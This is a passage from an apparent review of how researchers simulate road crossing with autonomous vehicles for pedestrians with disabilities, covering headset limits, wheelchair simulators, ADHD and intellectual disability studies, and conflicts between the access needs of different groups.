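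The headset's resolution may also have affected the comparison. At about 16 pixels per degree, it showed less detail than a person with 6/12 vision (half of normal sharpness) can see, and 6/12 was the weakest eyesight the researchers accepted in the hemianopia group.

Simulating visual field loss helps separate its effects from other effects of a brain injury. The simulation can't replace participants with the condition, because they may not notice what they are missing, while a person using the simulation sees a grey patch. The patch also lagged behind eye movements by an estimated 80 milliseconds.

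### Wheelchair users

Most wheelchair users cannot use walking platforms, and many cannot follow the instruction "step forward when you would cross". Lindner and Bogenberger (2023) describe two alternatives in *A Virtual Reality Wheelchair Simulator for Realistic Road User Behavior*. In the usual design, the wheelchair stands on rollers that measure how far its wheels turn. In their own design, the user drives a real wheelchair around a room while wearing a wireless headset. The chair accelerates and turns as it normally does, but the tracked area is only about 10 by 10 m, and any slope in the virtual street must also exist in the room.

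They track the wheels and the headset separately, which matters for timing. If a chair's footplates are 60 cm in front of the user's head and the chair moves at 1 m/s, the footplates enter the road 0.6 seconds before the head. That is six times the delay Schneider and colleagues corrected for in walkers. The chair's length also adds to the distance it has to travel to clear the lane. Eye height needs checking too, because a seated person can't see over a parked car that a standing adult can. Software that puts everyone's viewpoint at standing height would remove this disadvantage from the simulation.

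*Evaluation of power wheelchair driving performance in simulator* (Fraudet, Leblong and colleagues, 2024) is the best validation so far, but it took place indoors and had no traffic. Thirty-one experienced users drove three courses, both in a real powered wheelchair and on a moving platform with a headset. Collisions did not differ significantly on the two easier courses. On the hardest, which added a steeper ramp and another wheelchair crossing the path, people collided more often in the simulator. This casts some doubt on street studies, where oncoming cars are also moving obstacles, although the ramp may have caused some of the collisions. Participants also reported a higher mental load in the simulator. The study excluded people who steer with their head or mouth.

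Newer simulators have produced little evidence about crossing so far. *Wheelchair Virtual Reality Simulator ERA* describes an open-source system that tracks a real wheelchair. It also compares virtual with real use in two groups of five people. Sudhakaran, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an Immersive Experimental Platform to Investigate the Urban Mobility Experiences*, added eye tracking to study what wheelchair users see and what distracts them in the street. TU Delft plans a simulator specifically for road crossing. Wheelchair users should test these systems themselves, because developers have traditionally evaluated wheelchair controls with able-bodied people or mannequins, according to *Comparison of Manual, Automatic, and Voice Control in Wheelchair Navigation Simulation*.

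Work on wheelchair users and AVs has concentrated on design. Asha, Smith and colleagues explored visual displays, changes to the wheelchair and signals in the street in *Views from the Wheelchair* (2020). In *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they developed such interfaces over five weeks with a member of the research team who uses a powered wheelchair, and tried them in virtual reality. The sessions were remote, which avoided travel to a laboratory. One participant can point out problems that a team of walkers would miss, but can't show how common those problems are among other wheelchair users. This participant was also a co-author, and may have judged the designs more kindly than a stranger would.

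Even a good simulator may give misleading results if researchers use the wrong measure. Pecchini and Giuliani found that wheelchair users at crossings without traffic lights set off only when drivers had stopped completely (reported in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues, 2026). If they treat AVs the same way, a signal that appears during braking can't much shorten the time they take to enter the road, even if they find it useful.

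### People with intellectual disabilities

Haimerl and colleagues used online videos instead of virtual reality to show people with and without intellectual disabilities a car with no external signals, visual signals, sound, or both. Xu and colleagues report that sound alone did worse than visual or combined signals, and that combined signals improved quality and inclusion.

Participants in online video studies can answer at home, at their own pace, instead of wearing a heavy headset in an unfamiliar room. Researchers can also reach people who live far away more easily. But they learn what people think of a signal, not whether they would step into the road. They also don't control the volume, and a poor laptop speaker could make an audible signal seem worse than it is. If a relative or carer helps with the questions, some answers may reflect the helper's understanding.

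Fuest and colleagues found that people recognised a car's intention one to two seconds later on video than at a real road, which is another reason not to take crossing times from videos. A sensible next step would be to let the same people try the preferred signals on a quiet test track, with a familiar supporter nearby who has agreed not to prompt them.

### Adolescents with ADHD

Doerr, Baldassa and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent road safety*, compared 21 adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 21 without, all aged 11 to 16. None of those with ADHD were taking ADHD medication. Each participant wore a headset connected to a computer in a backpack and walked freely around a school or local gym, through eight virtual crossings and five virtual stretches of pavement. The traffic did not include AVs.

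| Average result | ADHD | Without ADHD | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways wandering while crossing | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Looked both ways before crossing | 52% | 35% | 0.021 |
| Crossed in a safe gap | 67% | 75% | 0.413 |
| Delay in avoiding a car door that opened | 3.50 s | 2.68 s | 0.004 |
| Time on the pavement with head turned sideways | 9.9% | 4.2% | about 0.01 |

The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for the last row, but the test statistic in that row corresponds to about 0.01. Doerr and colleagues made nine comparisons between the groups. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only the wandering while crossing and the slower reaction to the door remain significant.

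The adolescents with ADHD looked both ways more often, but this doesn't show that they noticed more, because Doerr and colleagues recorded head turns without checking whether participants had registered the cars. In an earlier virtual study by Stavrinos and colleagues, children with ADHD also behaved well at the kerb but then made riskier crossings. Doerr and colleagues found no significant difference in safe gaps, though a study with groups of 21 could easily fail to detect a real difference.

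For this group, the difficulty is the content of the scene. A nearly empty street may be too easy to reveal a problem with attention, while a new and colourful virtual world may distract people more than their own neighbourhood. Doerr and colleagues included a car horn as a distraction in some scenes, but averaged the results over scenes with and without it. Reporting the two sets of results separately would show whether the horn affected the ADHD group more. A longer practice session would help separate distractibility from curiosity about the headset.

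### When access needs conflict

Many proposed signals are useless to at least one group of pedestrians. *Including People with Impairments from the Start* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 publications on communication between vehicles and pedestrians and found that over 65% of the concepts relied on vision alone. Xu and colleagues report that a 2024 accessibility review by Enam and colleagues recommended combining signals because each type has its own weaknesses. They also cite a video study by Dey and colleagues, in which combined signals worked no better than single ones and could overwhelm people.

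| Design choice | Who may benefit | Who may have difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed spoken message | Blind and low-vision people | Deaf and hard of hearing people who catch only part of it |
| Sound without a visual signal | Blind people | Deaf people and people with intellectual disabilities |
| Text on the car | Deaf people who read English easily | Blind people, some signers and people who find reading hard |
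| Several signals at once | People who can't use one of them | People who find it hard to ignore extra information |
| Street without kerbs | Wheelchair users | Blind people who find the edge of the road by touch |

A study with only one disability group can't show that a signal is accessible to pedestrians with other disabilities. Even if 16 deaf participants understand a text display perfectly, a blind pedestrian at the same kerb can't see it. Averaging ratings across groups can hide a complete failure in a small group behind high scores from a large one. Researchers should test the same final design with every group it is meant for and report each group's results separately.

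Some conflicts have a practical solution. Boess and colleagues mention grooved or pebbled concrete on a dropped kerb, which lets a wheelchair through and lets a blind person detect where the pavement ends. A car could similarly keep its visible text short and send the longer message to blind pedestrians' phones, so that nobody else has to listen to it. That would help only people who carry a suitable phone, so the car would still need an audible signal.

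### When the simulator is the barrier

Researchers should use another method if an adaptation removes the behaviour they want to study, such as when a guide-dog user crosses without the dog, or when a headset restricts the head movements a wheelchair user steers with. They should also use another method for people who become ill in a headset, or who can follow the task in an ordinary room but not in the headset. Fraudet and colleagues warn that the higher mental load in their simulator limits its use for people with cognitive disorders.

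A short trial without traffic can show whether the simulator itself hinders a participant. The participant crosses an empty room in their usual way, then crosses an empty virtual street of the same width. If they need help or take far longer only in the simulator, the simulator will probably distort their response to a car as well. It is then reasonable to exclude them from the virtual trials, but excluding them from the whole study would leave the designers without results from them.

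Boess and colleagues interviewed 11 wheelchair users and accompanied six of them at a real crossing without traffic lights. They learnt about difficulties in controlling the chair's speed and the fear of getting trapped, which a simulator with a smooth floor could easily miss. Researchers can't compare two car signals under identical conditions on such a visit. They could do so with a Wizard of Oz car on a closed track, driven slowly and with a safety worker beside the participant, and people could still use their own dog, cane or wheelchair.
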